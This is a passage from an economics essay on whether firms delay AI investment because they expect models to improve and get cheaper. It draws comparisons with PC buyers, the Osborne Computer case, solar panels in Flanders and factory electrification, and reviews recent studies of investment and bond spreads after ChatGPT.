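Pay-per-use pricing further weakens the reason to wait, because a customer that has already deployed also benefits from later price cuts. In March 2026 Sam Altman described a future in which people buy intelligence from OpenAI on a meter, like electricity. Under metered pricing, the customer bears the risk of heavy use. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, after 5,000 engineers took up a coding tool that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

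Some sellers offer discounts for long contracts instead, which Watkins regards as a way for sellers to insure themselves against falling prices at the customer's expense. Suppose a firm now pays $1 million a year for the capability it needs, and the price of that capability falls tenfold each year. Over three years, the firm would pay $1.11 million without a contract, but $2.1 million with a three-year contract fixed at 30% below today's price.

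Suppliers may also send their own people to do the integration. *The Second Mover Advantage* (Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner, 2026) describes how a task force from BCG, a consultancy that sells this kind of help, converted two important applications in five days. The original estimate for the job was hundreds of person-days.

Such help could change the smaller insurer's decision. If a supplier did a quarter of the first integration for free, the insurer would save $0.25 million, and deploying now would be better than waiting even if it later had to rebuild everything. This holds only if the offer expires, because if the insurer could get the same help next year, waiting would still be better by $0.2 million. A supplier that wants early sales therefore has a reason to set a deadline.

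Free engineering may still have drawbacks for the insurer. The engineers leave with much of what they have learned, and they may build the system so closely around their employer's product that changing models becomes harder. Watkins sees AI developers' move from selling tokens to selling agents and finished work as an attempt to create such switching costs. He advises customers to insist on the right to take their prompts, workflows and test data elsewhere.

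### Advice never to wait

Some firms can do better by waiting, although consultancies and vendors often tell firms that any delay is a mistake. If the smaller insurer could not rebuild its system, it would be $0.8 million better off waiting. Lost learning and lost customers would have to cost it as much as a year of savings before waiting stopped being the better choice.

Levin and colleagues urge companies to go "all-in" on AI now. They argue that the reward for investing rises as AI becomes cheaper and more reliable, then falls as competitors catch up, and that this reward is now at its peak in most industries. Yet their account of the past suggests that a company that waited until 2025 timed its investment well. The earliest adopters often lost money, the next group overpaid, and a company can now put its first system into use in three to six months instead of eighteen or more.

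BCG's evidence that the time for waiting has ended is weaker. It describes its curves of cost and reward as illustrative. Companies that had integrated AI strategically were more than four times as likely to see a significant effect on profit as companies still running early pilots, but firms tend to expand projects that work, so early success may have led to the integration. The same report found that 60% of companies see minimal returns despite heavy investment. It also recommends starting now in finance, human resources and procurement, even though it doesn't expect the peak there for another 18 to 36 months.

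BCG has an interest in selling this work, though its advice may still be right. A consultancy can earn fees from both the first integration and the rebuild, while its client bears the cost of the rework and so has a reason to wait.

Watkins, who teaches at IMD, a business school that sells courses on AI, also warns against treating falling prices as a reason to delay, but his advice is more selective. He suggests that firms estimate when each capability they want will become cheap and widely available. If they expect that to happen in less than eighteen months, they should buy the capability on a contract of no more than a year instead of building it. They should build only a few projects that need the newest models, after short trials with targets set in advance. An insurer that followed this advice would start using AI at once but put off much of its custom integration.

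## Did buyers of computing equipment wait for better machines?

For decades, computer buyers could be fairly sure that a better machine would soon cost less. If expected progress delays purchases in any market, it should have delayed them in this one.

### A test among manufacturers

Few studies directly test Rosenberg's claim that firms wait because they expect improvements. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled firms that expect a technology to improve, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of the circuit-board manufacturers from Hoppe's survey, and found support for Rosenberg. The manufacturers' choice of an assembly process is much closer to the insurer's decision than a household's choice of PC is.

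The manufacturers may still have had other reasons to delay. The more skilled ones were slower to adopt. They probably knew more about coming improvements, but they may also have known more about the process's existing faults.

Weiss also showed that when a firm learns about a technology and expects it to improve, its best decision process is non-monotonic, meaning that better news about the technology can move the firm further from buying it. Suppose, for example, that an insurer can buy a claims system only once. The system costs $1.0 million this year and $1.3 million next year, when a discount ends, but next year's version will be worth 25% more. The insurer runs a trial to find out what today's version is worth.

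| Value of today's version, according to the trial | Gain from buying now | Gain from waiting | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9m | −$0.1m | −$0.175m | Don't buy |
| $1.1m | $0.1m | $0.075m | Buy now |
| $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.2m | Wait |

A 25% improvement is worth more to an insurer that already gets a lot from the system. An outsider who saw this insurer run a trial and then buy nothing might conclude that the trial had failed, when it had gone very well.

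### Waiting or not interested?

Sales figures alone don't show whether a household that buys no computer this year is waiting for a better one or doesn't want one at all. Gordon (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Consumer Replacement Cycles in the PC Processor Industry*, tried to distinguish the two cases for American households between January 1993 and June 2004 by combining sales of Intel and AMD processors with telephone survey data on which processors households had in their PCs. When sales of new processors are high, many buyers must be replacing a PC if old processors are disappearing from homes, whereas more of the buyers must be new if the old processors stay in use.

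Gordon then compared two kinds of model, one with short-sighted buyers who consider only the current month and one with forward-looking buyers who forecast prices and speeds from past trends and compare buying now with buying later. On Gordon's measure, the gap between model and data was 0.172 for the short-sighted model and 0.121 for a comparable forward-looking one. The short-sighted model was particularly poor at explaining why so many households took so long to buy their first PC.

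The best version scored 0.081. In it, about 14% of households cared more about speed and the rest cared more about price. Households in this version replaced their PC every 3.3 years on average, compared with 2.5 years in the short-sighted model.

The difference of about ten months doesn't measure how long buyers waited for better PCs, because Gordon's short-sighted buyers ignore both future improvements and the years of use they would get from a PC bought today. A fairer test of waiting would use buyers who plan for those years of use but expect no progress. Gordon also assumed how much buyers care about the future instead of estimating it, though the results changed little under other assumptions.

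Households may instead have bought late because PCs became more useful, for instance once the internet arrived. Gordon's main estimates hardly changed when the model let buyers value speed more over time. But Gordon accepted that data on individual buyers might also fit a model of short-sighted people whose tastes change.

The study also estimates that households would have replaced their PCs 8.7% sooner if processors had improved 25% faster at the same prices, and 23.8% sooner if they had improved 50% faster. The simple upgrade formula, in which the best interval between upgrades is √(2I/a), predicts about 11% and 18%. Like a firm that can upgrade repeatedly, these households would buy more often if progress were faster.

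This effect weakened as the market matured. 25% faster progress would have shortened the replacement time by about 12% in 1995, but only by about 7% in 2003. Households were also keeping their PCs longer, for an average of 3.7 years after 1999 compared with 2.7 before. Some still used a 486 processor in 2000, although Intel had stopped selling it in 1995. Many of these owners probably found their old PC good enough and weren't waiting for a better one. An insurer whose system already handles claims for cracked windscreens correctly might ignore new AI models for the same reason.

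Gautam Gowrisankaran and Marc Rysman found evidence of delay in a 2012 study of digital camcorders, which were also getting better and cheaper quickly. Demand was about 25% less sensitive to price over a year than over a month, because some of the sales lost to a high price came back within the year. This suggests that those buyers had only postponed their purchases. As Gordon points out, an earlier version of the study simplified expectations by assuming that buyers tracked a single figure for everything future camcorders would offer.

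Neither study has survey data on what buyers expected, and both concern households. Their results make it likely that some buyers delayed, but waiting clearly did not stop most people from buying. The share of American households with a PC rose from 28% in 1993 to 74% in 2004, while average processor speed doubled about every two years.

### When a seller announces a better machine

The announcement of a new product should show the effect of expectations more clearly, because it changes what buyers expect without changing the product already on sale. The best-known case gave its name to the "Osborne effect", in which customers stop buying a product because its maker has announced a better one.

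Osborne Computer introduced one of the first portable computers, the Osborne 1, in 1981. It cost $1,795, including software worth about $1,500. *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation* (Fischer, 2015) reports that the company sold 10,000 a month at its peak. Early in 1983 the company's founder, Adam Osborne, began showing the next model, the Executive, to journalists who agreed to print nothing until mid-April. Dealers heard about it anyway and cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1. "We had an April with no income," Osborne told the *Wall Street Journal* that summer (Technologizer, *The machine, the man, and the dawn of the portable computing revolution*, 2011). The company filed for bankruptcy in September, and its staff fell from more than a thousand to 27.

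The buyers who held off in this story were dealers. They had more reason to wait than most users did, because a dealer has to sell outdated computers at a loss, while an owner can keep using theirs.

In a later memoir written with the columnist John Dvorak, Osborne claimed to have invented the story about April to hide deeper problems. Osborne said the Executive was announced on April 17 and reached customers in the first week of May, which left hardly any time for waiting. According to Technologizer, however, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in January that new models were coming, so dealers had about four months of uncertainty.

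There are several other explanations for the collapse. The Register's *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (2005) reports one from Charles Eicher, who used to repair the machines, and Dvorak confirmed it. According to Eicher, sales had slowed for a while but were recovering when a vice-president found $150,000 worth of circuit boards for the old model. The company then spent $2 million turning them into finished computers, partly because the moulds for the plastic cases no longer existed. Fischer, a former curator of technology at the Henry Ford museum, blames manufacturing problems and a power struggle between Osborne and the new chief executive, and writes that the Osborne effect "did not actually happen". Thom Hogan, who worked at the company, thought it never had enough cash to support its growth.

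Competitors were also taking Osborne's customers. A press report from the time, reproduced in Kaypro Journal, quotes the analyst David Lawrence, who thought that announcing the Executive early had been a "textbook mistake" because dealers stopped ordering the old machine. But Lawrence also said that a rival, Kaypro, had "really taken the market away". By then, Osborne had cut the price of the Osborne 1 by $700, to $1,295. Buyers who chose a Kaypro or a Compaq weren't waiting for better technology, because they could already buy it from another company.

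The company probably lost some orders that spring because of the announcement, but the announcement is a poor explanation for the bankruptcy. Both sides of the dispute rely mainly on Adam Osborne's statements, and he had a reason to blame the announcement at first and the banks and the chief executive later.

Dvorak thought the idea came from what happened to another company, North Star, which is a simpler case. In about 1978, North Star sold a device that connected floppy disk drives to a computer. Before it had any to ship, it announced a new version that would store twice as much on each disk at the same price. The Register quotes Dvorak's recollection that sales of the old version "stopped dead" and that the company nearly went broke while it hurried to finish the new one. Customers knew what they would gain and what it would cost, and they could not upgrade the old version to the new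 one. Dvorak knew of no company that had gone bankrupt because of an early announcement.

Announcements may matter more when customers benefit from using the same system as others. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in a 1986 model that an announcement can decide whether a new, incompatible technology replaces the old one. Suppose a system is worth $1 more to each user for every person who uses it. The old system has 300 users, and another 100 people choose a system each year. Next year a new system will appear that is worth $350 more to each user, not counting the value of having other users.

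If nobody knows about the new system, this year's buyers choose the old one, which then has 400 users. Next year's 100 buyers would each get $500 from the old system and only $450 from the new one, even if they all chose it, so they choose the old one too. If an announcement persuades this year's buyers to wait, 200 people choose together next year. The old system would still give each of them $500, but the new one would give them $550.

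An insurer gains little when other insurers use the same AI model, so this effect is probably weak for models. It could be stronger for claims software that exchanges files with repair shops, because each shop would rather support one system than three.

### Why businesses bought so many computers anyway

American businesses bought more computers while prices were falling fastest, the opposite of what one might expect if falling prices made them wait. Their yearly spending on computers and related equipment rose from about $40 billion in 1990 to about $100 billion in 2000, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Over the same decade, prices adjusted for quality fell by roughly 15–25% in a typical year. Karl Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated that investment in computing equipment, also adjusted for quality, grew by about 44% a year between 1992 and 1998.

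Economists explain the incentive to wait using the user cost of capital, the cost to a firm of having a machine for a year. Suppose a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5%, the machine loses 10% of its value each year through wear, and the price of an equivalent new one falls 25% a year. In the first year, the firm pays $50 in interest and loses $100 to wear and $250 to the falling price. The machine has to earn about $400 that year, or 40% of its price, to be worth buying now. (The exact figure is $375, because the wear applies to a machine that has already become cheaper.) If prices were stable, it would have to earn only $150.

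A firm that could earn $300 a year with the computer should therefore wait, although it would buy at once if prices were stable. But each year's price cut also reduces how much the computer has to earn.

| Years from now | Price of the computer | What it must earn that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 1 | $750 | $300 |
| 2 | $563 | $225 |
| 3 | $422 | $169 |
| 4 | $316 | $127 |

A bank that could save $2,000 a year by using the computer to calculate interest on its accounts would buy it immediately. If the price stayed at $1,000, a use that earns $150 a year would just pay for itself today, but with prices falling, the buyer would wait nearly three and a half years. A use that earns only $50 a year would never be worthwhile at $1,000, but falling prices make it worthwhile after a little more than seven years.

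Falling prices delay some purchases and make others possible for the first time. Spending can boom even while many firms are waiting, as long as enough new uses become worthwhile each year. In the 1990s, firms spent more on computing even though each unit of computing power cost less, so the quantity they bought must have grown faster than prices fell. Economic growth also helped raise spending, as did the internet, which gave firms more uses for computers.

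Some firms may therefore have waited despite the boom. Total spending over a decade would not show the purchases they skipped. A better test would compare two groups of firms that face the same price today but expect different prices next year. In the example, the group that expects stable prices would buy equipment for every use that earns between $150 and $400, while the group that expects a 25% fall would buy for none of them.

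### How AI integration differs from a computer

The rule that compares the first year's savings with the rework cost is a similar calculation, with rework in place of the falling price. Suppose the large insurer had to change models once a year, each change took a month or two, and cost was proportional to time. At 5% interest, its eighteen-month project would have to save about 11–16% of its original cost a year, which is close to the figure for a computer at stable prices. The required saving would be higher if the insurer also redesigned its claims process to make use of each new model, or if it expected the reusable part of the work to become cheaper next year.

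PC buyers who stayed with compatible machines had little to redo when they upgraded, because their old programs usually ran on the new processor. But owners of an Osborne 1 might need new programs for their next computer, because the Osborne 1 used an operating system called CP/M and the market was moving to machines compatible with IBM's PC.

A firm could also sell an old computer or give it to an employee who needed less speed. A used computer might sell for very little, and Gordon assumed that households kept or threw away their old machines. But another user could still use the firm's old computer, whereas nobody else can use the insurer's integration work. A household could also keep using a 486 for years after Intel stopped selling it, while the insurer has to adapt its system whenever the developer retires the model.

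Renting removes some of the reasons for waiting. A cloud service, which rents out computing power over the internet, owns the machines and takes the loss when their price falls, but it passes that loss on to customers through the rent. If the rent just covered the user cost, a customer in the example would pay $400 for the first year and $300 for the second. A firm that could earn $300 a year would still wait until the second year to start, as it would if it had to buy.

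Buying and renting differ when nobody knows how fast prices will fall. A buyer might want the computer to earn well over $400 in case the price drops by half, while a customer who can stop renting at any time only has to compare this month's rent with this month's benefit. The cloud service takes on the risk of a sudden price drop, which it can spread across many customers, and it can move machines from one customer to another.

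The insurer already gets its AI models this way, paying by the token and owning no chips. It could also rent a finished claims system from a software company, which would adapt the system to each new model once for all its customers. The insurer would still have to retest the system on its own claims and show its adjusters what had changed, but it would no longer have to rewrite the prompts and code.

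## Did expected improvement slow investment in energy technology?

American households replaced their PCs about every three years, but insulation, solar panels and factory machinery can last for decades. Someone who buys these is much like a firm that can adopt only once, and loses more if something better appears soon afterward. Many households and factory owners did invest surprisingly late. Whether they were waiting for better technology depends on how much of their spending they could not recover and which improvements they had reason to expect.

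### Insulating a house

*Bridging the Energy Efficiency Gap* (Gillingham and Palmer, 2013) describes the energy-efficiency gap as the failure of households and firms to make energy-saving investments that seem to be worth more than they cost. Economists often express the gap as an implicit discount rate, the interest rate at which the buyer's choice would make sense. Suppose that $1,000 of insulation would permanently cut a household's heating bill by $150 a year. A household that refuses it acts as if it could earn more than 15% a year elsewhere, although its savings account pays 5%. Jerry Hausman's 1979 study of air conditioner buyers found implicit rates of about 5% for the wealthiest households and about 90% for the poorest.

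Metcalf and Hassett (1993), in *Energy Conservation Investment*, argued that households with high implicit rates may be acting sensibly. Insulation can't be resold once it is installed, and the amount it saves depends on future energy prices. A household that waits can avoid insulating just before energy becomes cheap. In their simulations, a household should require about four times the usual return. If the usual return is 5%, insulation that costs $1,000 would have to save $200 a year, so the household would be right to turn it down if it saved only $150. They concluded that tax subsidies for such purchases would probably achieve little, and preferred efficiency standards and energy taxes.

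The household in this argument is waiting to see how energy prices change, and has no particular reason to expect better insulation. So even if Metcalf and Hassett are right, the delay they explain comes from uncertainty and has little to do with expected progress.

Uncertainty would also have to be very high to explain a factor of four. In the option formula, with 5% interest and no average growth, the value of the savings would need a volatility of about 47% a year, which is more typical of a single company's shares. Electricity prices are much steadier. Bauner and Crago (2013), in *Adoption of Residential Solar Power Under Uncertainty*, used Massachusetts prices from 1985 to 2013, and their estimates imply a volatility of about 9%. At that level, insulation would need to be worth only about 1.3 times its cost. An earlier version of Metcalf and Hassett's work used data from 1955 to 1981,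 which included two oil crises, but the gap between 9% and 47% is still large.

The option to wait also doesn't explain why Hausman's implicit rates were so much higher for poorer households. They face much the same energy prices as richer ones and would learn no more by waiting, but they are more likely to be short of cash or unable to borrow cheaply. A household whose air conditioner breaks down in July has to replace it immediately, so the option to wait can't explain why it picks a cheap, inefficient model. The argument works better for insulation, which a household can add in any year.

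### When a household should buy solar panels

Solar panels are a better test, because their price was falling and buyers could expect it to fall further. In *Adoption of residential solar power under uncertainty*, the published version of the same study, Bauner and Crago (2015) simulated Massachusetts households that could install panels at any time. They found that a household should wait until the benefits exceed the installation cost by 60%. Without subsidies, the median household following this rule would adopt eight years later than one that bought as soon as it would break even.

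Bauner and Crago attribute the delay to uncertainty, but the households in their model also expect panels to get cheaper. In the 2013 version, the cost of an installation after rebates falls by about 4% a year and the discount rate is 5%. A household that waits a year therefore gains about 9% of the price (5% in interest and 4% from the price cut), but loses about 5% of the value of the benefits because they all start a year later. It should wait until the benefits are worth about 1.8 times the price, since beyond that point 5% of the benefits is more than 9% of the price.

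That calculation involves no uncertainty at all. If the household instead faced the uncertainty that the 2013 version estimated, but expected no trend in costs or savings, the threshold would be about 1.4. The expected price cuts are thus the stronger reason to wait. (The 2013 version gives 1.8 as the threshold with trends and uncertainty combined, but it seems to have treated monthly figures for electricity savings as yearly ones. The published figure is 1.6.)

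Expected progress also has a large effect in other models. According to Bauner and Crago, Ansar and Sparks (2009) found that expected improvement in solar panels affected the required return more than the trend in energy prices did. In *Innovation subsidies versus consumer subsidies*, Torani, Rausser and Zilberman (2016) found that rapid innovation may delay adoption if buyers correctly foresee its effect on prices.

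All of these models describe what a patient, well-informed household should do. Bauner and Crago note in their 2013 version that simulated adoption is slow, as it is in reality. But real adoption would also be slow if many households rented their homes, had no money to spare or had never thought about solar panels.

### What households in Flanders did

De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, studied solar panel purchases in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium, where a generous subsidy scheme began in 2006. Households received a certificate for each megawatt-hour their panels produced, and the local grid company had to buy it at a guaranteed price. People who installed panels in 2006 got €450 per certificate for 20 years, but by the end of 2012 new buyers got only €90 for 10 years.

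At a market interest rate of 3%, the benefits of solar panels exceeded their costs throughout these seven years, yet very few households bought them before 2009. By the end of 2012, about 220,000 had, or 8.3% of households. De Groote and Verboven suggest that households may have held off at first because they were waiting for a better opportunity, or because they gave too little weight to benefits that would arrive over 20 years.

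De Groote and Verboven studied how households weighed the future, using a model in which each household decides every month whether to buy one of five sizes of system or wait. The government changed the value of the certificates several times, which altered the future benefits of buying but not the price of the panels. De Groote and Verboven estimated from the sales response that households discounted future benefits at 15% a year after inflation. Households would pay only about 50 cents today for benefits worth €1 at the market interest rate.

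A household that will pay only 50 cents per euro of benefits is demanding benefits worth twice the cost, the same threshold as in McDonald and Siegel's standard case. Metcalf and Hassett's households were allowing for the value of waiting, but in this market the option to wait does little to explain why people seemed to undervalue future savings. De Groote and Verboven's model already includes that option, and leaving it out changed the estimated rate only from 15.1% to 14.8%.

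The study is much less informative about how many households put off buying because they expected cheaper panels. De Groote and Verboven tried to estimate separately how much households cared about being able to buy later, and got a monthly discount factor of 0.43 with a standard error of 0.35. That is consistent with anything from ignoring next month entirely to caring about it as much as the present one. Nearly all the information in the data came from the certificates.

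Distrust of the government might also explain the high discount rate. If households expected the government to stop paying for certificates after five years, the estimated rate would be close to the market rate. The government never broke its promise to pay, although in 2015 it introduced a grid fee of about €368 a year for owners of a typical system. Or households might have judged the panels by their payback period. The estimated rate would also be close to the market rate if they valued the benefits after that period at less than a fifth of their true worth.

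### Why solar spread while panels got cheaper

After adjusting for inflation, the price of a typical 4-kilowatt system in Flanders fell from €21,700 in May 2009 to €8,800 at the end of 2012. That is about 22% a year, as fast as computer prices fell in the 1990s. With prices falling at that rate, the calculation used for Massachusetts implies that, at 3% interest, a household should wait until the benefits are worth more than eight times the price. Even at the 15% rate that De Groote and Verboven estimated, it should wait until they are worth about two and a half times the price.

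Yet sales took off in this period, probably mainly because the subsidy for new buyers was shrinking too. In 2009 the certificates from a 4-kilowatt system were worth about €20,000 over their lifetime. A household that waited a year could expect to pay about €4,800 less for its panels. But if the certificates lost a quarter of their value for new buyers in the meantime, the household would give up €5,000, so it would do slightly better to buy at once.

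The timing of sales fits this explanation. The government announced most cuts a few months ahead, and the cuts applied only to households that had not yet bought. Sales rose gradually during 2009 and peaked sharply just before the January 2010 cut. They did the same before the next cut, in January 2011, and before several later ones.

These peaks are good evidence that households timed their purchases carefully, as they would also have to do if they were waiting for a lower price. But these households were reacting to the prospect of a worse deal. Some who bought in December 2009 would otherwise have waited for cheaper panels, while others had perhaps been meaning to buy for months and needed a deadline. The sales figures don't show how many buyers were in each group.

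Bauner and Crago describe a 2004 model by Isik that predicts the same response among farmers who can adopt a new technology. The farmers invest sooner if they think an existing subsidy may end, and later if they think the government may introduce one. So a government can slow sales just by discussing a subsidy, much as a company can by announcing its next product too early.

It also matters that Flemish buyers knew their subsidy in advance. Massachusetts instead used tradable credits, whose price fell from $570 per megawatt-hour to as little as $200 during 2012. In Bauner and Crago's 2013 simulations, a credit worth $500 led to earlier adoption than a cash rebate if households bought as soon as they would break even. If households also considered the value of waiting, the rebate led to earlier adoption, because with credits they could wait to see where the price went.

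Finally, a solar panel keeps producing electricity after a better one appears. De Groote and Verboven assumed that a system would last 20 years and lose about 1% of its output each year, regardless of the price of new ones. Owners almost never replaced their panels, because they would have lost their certificates. A household that bought in 2009 might regret having paid €4,800 more than its neighbour did a year later, but it lost nothing else and never had to spend money to keep up with newer panels.

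Falling prices also made solar panels worthwhile for households that would never have bought them at the old price, just as falling computer prices brought in new buyers during the computer boom.

### Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. Electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, but their share rose to about 12% in 1904, 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The 1899, 1909 and 1929 shares come from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), and the 1919 share comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, imply the 1904 share.

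A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

Factories went electric in three ways. The simplest was to replace the engine with a motor and keep the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Under the next system, group drive, several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Under unit drive, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

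Replacing the engine alone saved little money. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%. Wengenroth's *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* similarly finds that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established.

The larger gain came from rearranging the work. Without shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. The engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. But to get the full benefit, an owner might have to give up a usable building.

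Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building and equipment. The owner of the old factory should keep it, because electrifying would raise the yearly cost from $100,000 to $110,000. But a manufacturer with no factory would have to pay for a building and equipment either way. If those cost $25,000 a year for a new steam factory, its total cost would be $125,000 a year, so this manufacturer should build the electric one.

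Neither owner expects motors to improve. The owner of the old factory delays only because it is already paid for and still works. David and Wright think factories were slow to adopt electricity before the 1920s mainly because it was unprofitable to replace serviceable plants designed for steam and water power. Electricity from utilities also became much cheaper in real terms after 1914–17, and in the 1920s good conditions for investment led firms to build new, fully electric factories.

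Manufacturers also had reason to expect better electric drive. During the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, but by 1904 most observers thought it would eventually take over for nearly all large ones. An owner who installed group drive in 1904 could expect its shafts to become obsolete. One engineer remarked at the time that the only question left was "what kind of motor drive" to use, and such doubt can make a buyer wait.

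However, manufacturers kept buying group drive. It was a major form of electric drive until the end of the First World War, and it still had vigorous defenders in 1926. Cost explains this better than waiting does. With unit drive, each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory might need five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive.

Few manufacturers seem to have waited for cheaper power from the utilities, either. Owners who expected it had no reason to avoid motors, which would run just as well on cheaper electricity, but they had a good reason not to build their own generators. Yet between 1899 and 1909, 60 to 70% of the motor capacity in factories ran on power that the factories generated themselves, and their steam-powered generating capacity grew nearly a hundredfold.

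Devine describes several companies that chose electric drive when they built new factories. If owners had mainly been waiting for better motors, these companies should have hesitated too. The country's largest nut and bolt maker designed its plant near Niagara Falls around group drive soon after cheap hydroelectric power arrived there in 1895. Two years later, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts from a central engine. These examples fit the explanation that existing plant slowed adoption, but they don't show how common electric drive was in new factories. They come largely from engineering magazines, which had little reason to write about a new factory that used steam.

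A few old plants kept using an electric motor to turn their original shafts until the 1960s. Unit drive was mature by then, so their owners could not still have been waiting for it to improve.

### What carries over to AI

| Case | What was sunk | What buyers could expect to improve | Did that expectation cause delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home insulation | The insulation and the work of fitting it | Very little, though energy prices might change | Probably not |
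| Rooftop solar | The panels and their installation | The price, which fell about 22% a year in Flanders from 2009 to 2012 | Possibly before 2009, but nobody has measured it |
| Factory electrification | The old factory, as well as any new motors and shafts | The type of drive and the price of power | Little sign of it |

An established insurer is in a similar position to the owner of a steam-powered factory. It has already paid for its claims software and trained its adjusters, and the old process still works. To justify adoption, AI therefore has to lower running costs by enough to pay for the whole integration. An insurer with a poor claims system, or none, needs a smaller improvement.

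The factories also suggest that a firm can adopt a technology early and get little from it for years. An insurer that gives each adjuster an AI assistant but doesn't change the order of the work is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts.

The comparison with solar panels is less close. A panel bought in 2009 can run for 20 years without help from its maker, whereas the insurer has to pay for rework whenever the developer retires its model. This gives the insurer a reason to wait that the Flemish households did not have. But the insurer can also move to the better model and keep its records and tests, while a household that wanted newer panels would have had to buy a whole new system and give up its certificates.

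No government offers insurers an AI subsidy that shrinks every January. But if a supplier offered them free engineering until a set date, a burst of contracts just before that date would be weak evidence of how much they expect AI to improve.

Comparing new firms with established ones could help show whether old systems or expected progress is slowing investment. An insurer founded this year has no old claims process to protect, but it faces the same prospect of better models. If new insurers build around AI while established ones do not, the old systems are probably the main obstacle. Expected progress would be a more likely cause if both held back from projects that would already be profitable.

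## Are firms delaying AI investment for this reason now?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, found that older firms use AI less than younger ones. This suggests that old systems hold firms back more than expected AI progress does. The evidence is weak, though, because the survey counts any use of AI, even a chatbot subscription.

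Better evidence would separate firms that are waiting for better AI from firms that doubt what AI can do today.

| What to compare | If firms are waiting for better AI | If firms doubt today's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and custom integration | They subscribe freely and put off integration | They hold back from both |
| Projects with high and low rework costs | They delay longer where rework costs more | Rework makes little difference |
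| Managers who expect fast and slow progress | Those who expect fast progress delay more | Expectations make little difference |
| Investment before and after news that progress is slowing | They start building | They hold back as before |

The last comparison would be especially useful, because hardly any other cause of delay would make firms invest more after disappointing news about AI.

To test Tewari's prediction that uncertainty favours pilots over full deployment, researchers would need records that follow individual projects from pilot to deployment or abandonment. Tewari suggests looking in public procurement inventories, software repositories and repeated company surveys. Counting deployed systems would not be enough, because a firm with many pilots may be unable to commit or may be building skills for later. The evidence so far comes mostly from comparisons of whole firms.

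### Investment after ChatGPT's release

The study closest to a direct test is *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026), by Gandhi, Kedia, Lu, Pan and Wei. According to Tewari, they found that firms with greater workforce exposure to generative AI reduced investment after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A firm has high exposure if many of its employees do tasks that AI could take over or help with. The paper attributes the fall to uncertainty about AI and the option to wait.

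This fits real-options theory, but most of a firm's total investment usually goes to buildings, equipment and other things besides AI. Suppose that in late 2022 an insurer was considering building a $5.0 million call centre. The centre would be worth $6.5 million if people kept answering most calls and $4.0 million if AI took over, and the insurer thought these equally likely. Building at once would gain $0.25 million on average. If the insurer could wait a year at no cost and learn which would happen, it would build only if people were going to keep answering most calls, and its average gain would be $0.75 million.

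The insurer in this example delays a project because it expects better AI, but the project itself doesn't involve AI. The insurer might even be building an AI claims system in the meantime. So investment at exposed firms could fall because they expect AI progress, even if none of them is delaying AI deployment.

Firms may also have cut back for reasons unrelated to waiting. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many exposed firms are in industries, such as software, that had expanded quickly during the pandemic. These firms might have cut back in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never appeared.

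Yue and Zhou's *The Option Value of Waiting* (2025) examines the question using firms' market value. Tewari describes it as a study of AI investment, exposure to uncertainty, organisational learning and valuation, and cites it alongside *Awaiting the Prompt?* as evidence that uncertainty can suppress irreversible investment and make waiting more valuable. Share prices can show whether investors value a firm's freedom to wait, but they are much weaker evidence of whether managers waited and, if so, whether they were waiting for a better model or for proof that the present one works.

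### What worried bond investors

A companion study, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tracked from 2021 to 2024 the prices of 10,245 bonds issued by 800 American firms. It measured each firm's credit spread, the extra interest the firm pays compared with the US government, and checked whether spreads changed differently at more exposed firms after ChatGPT's release.

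Spreads at the more exposed firms widened relative to those at other firms, by 6.2 to 7.9 basis points for each standard deviation of exposure. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the average spread was 149.) The gap lasted through the following year. It was still about 7 basis points in a comparison of firms in the same industry in the same month, and it disappeared in a test that set ChatGPT's release a year earlier. The link between exposure and borrowing costs therefore looks solid.

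Yet the share prices of exposed firms rose around ChatGPT's release, by 1.7% per standard deviation of exposure according to an estimate cited by Gandhi and colleagues. They attribute the contrast to the different claims that shareholders and lenders have on a firm.

Suppose a firm worth $100 million owes $80 million, so its shares are worth $20 million. AI then makes it equally likely that the firm will be worth $160 million or $60 million, which raises its average value to $110 million. The greater uncertainty hurts the lenders, who will get back $80 million in the good case but only $60 million in the bad one, an average of $70 million. It helps the shareholders, who will have $80 million or nothing, an average of $40 million.

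The model behind this explanation is about uncertainty over the AI that already exists. A firm that adopts AI gains

p × S/r − κ,

where p is the chance that adoption succeeds, S is the yearly saving if it does, r is the discount rate and κ is the cost of adopting. The firm does not know the cost, the chance of success or the productivity gain that determines S. But these are fixed quantities, and no better technology arrives later. A firm in this model would have just as much reason to wait if AI progress had stopped for good in November 2022.

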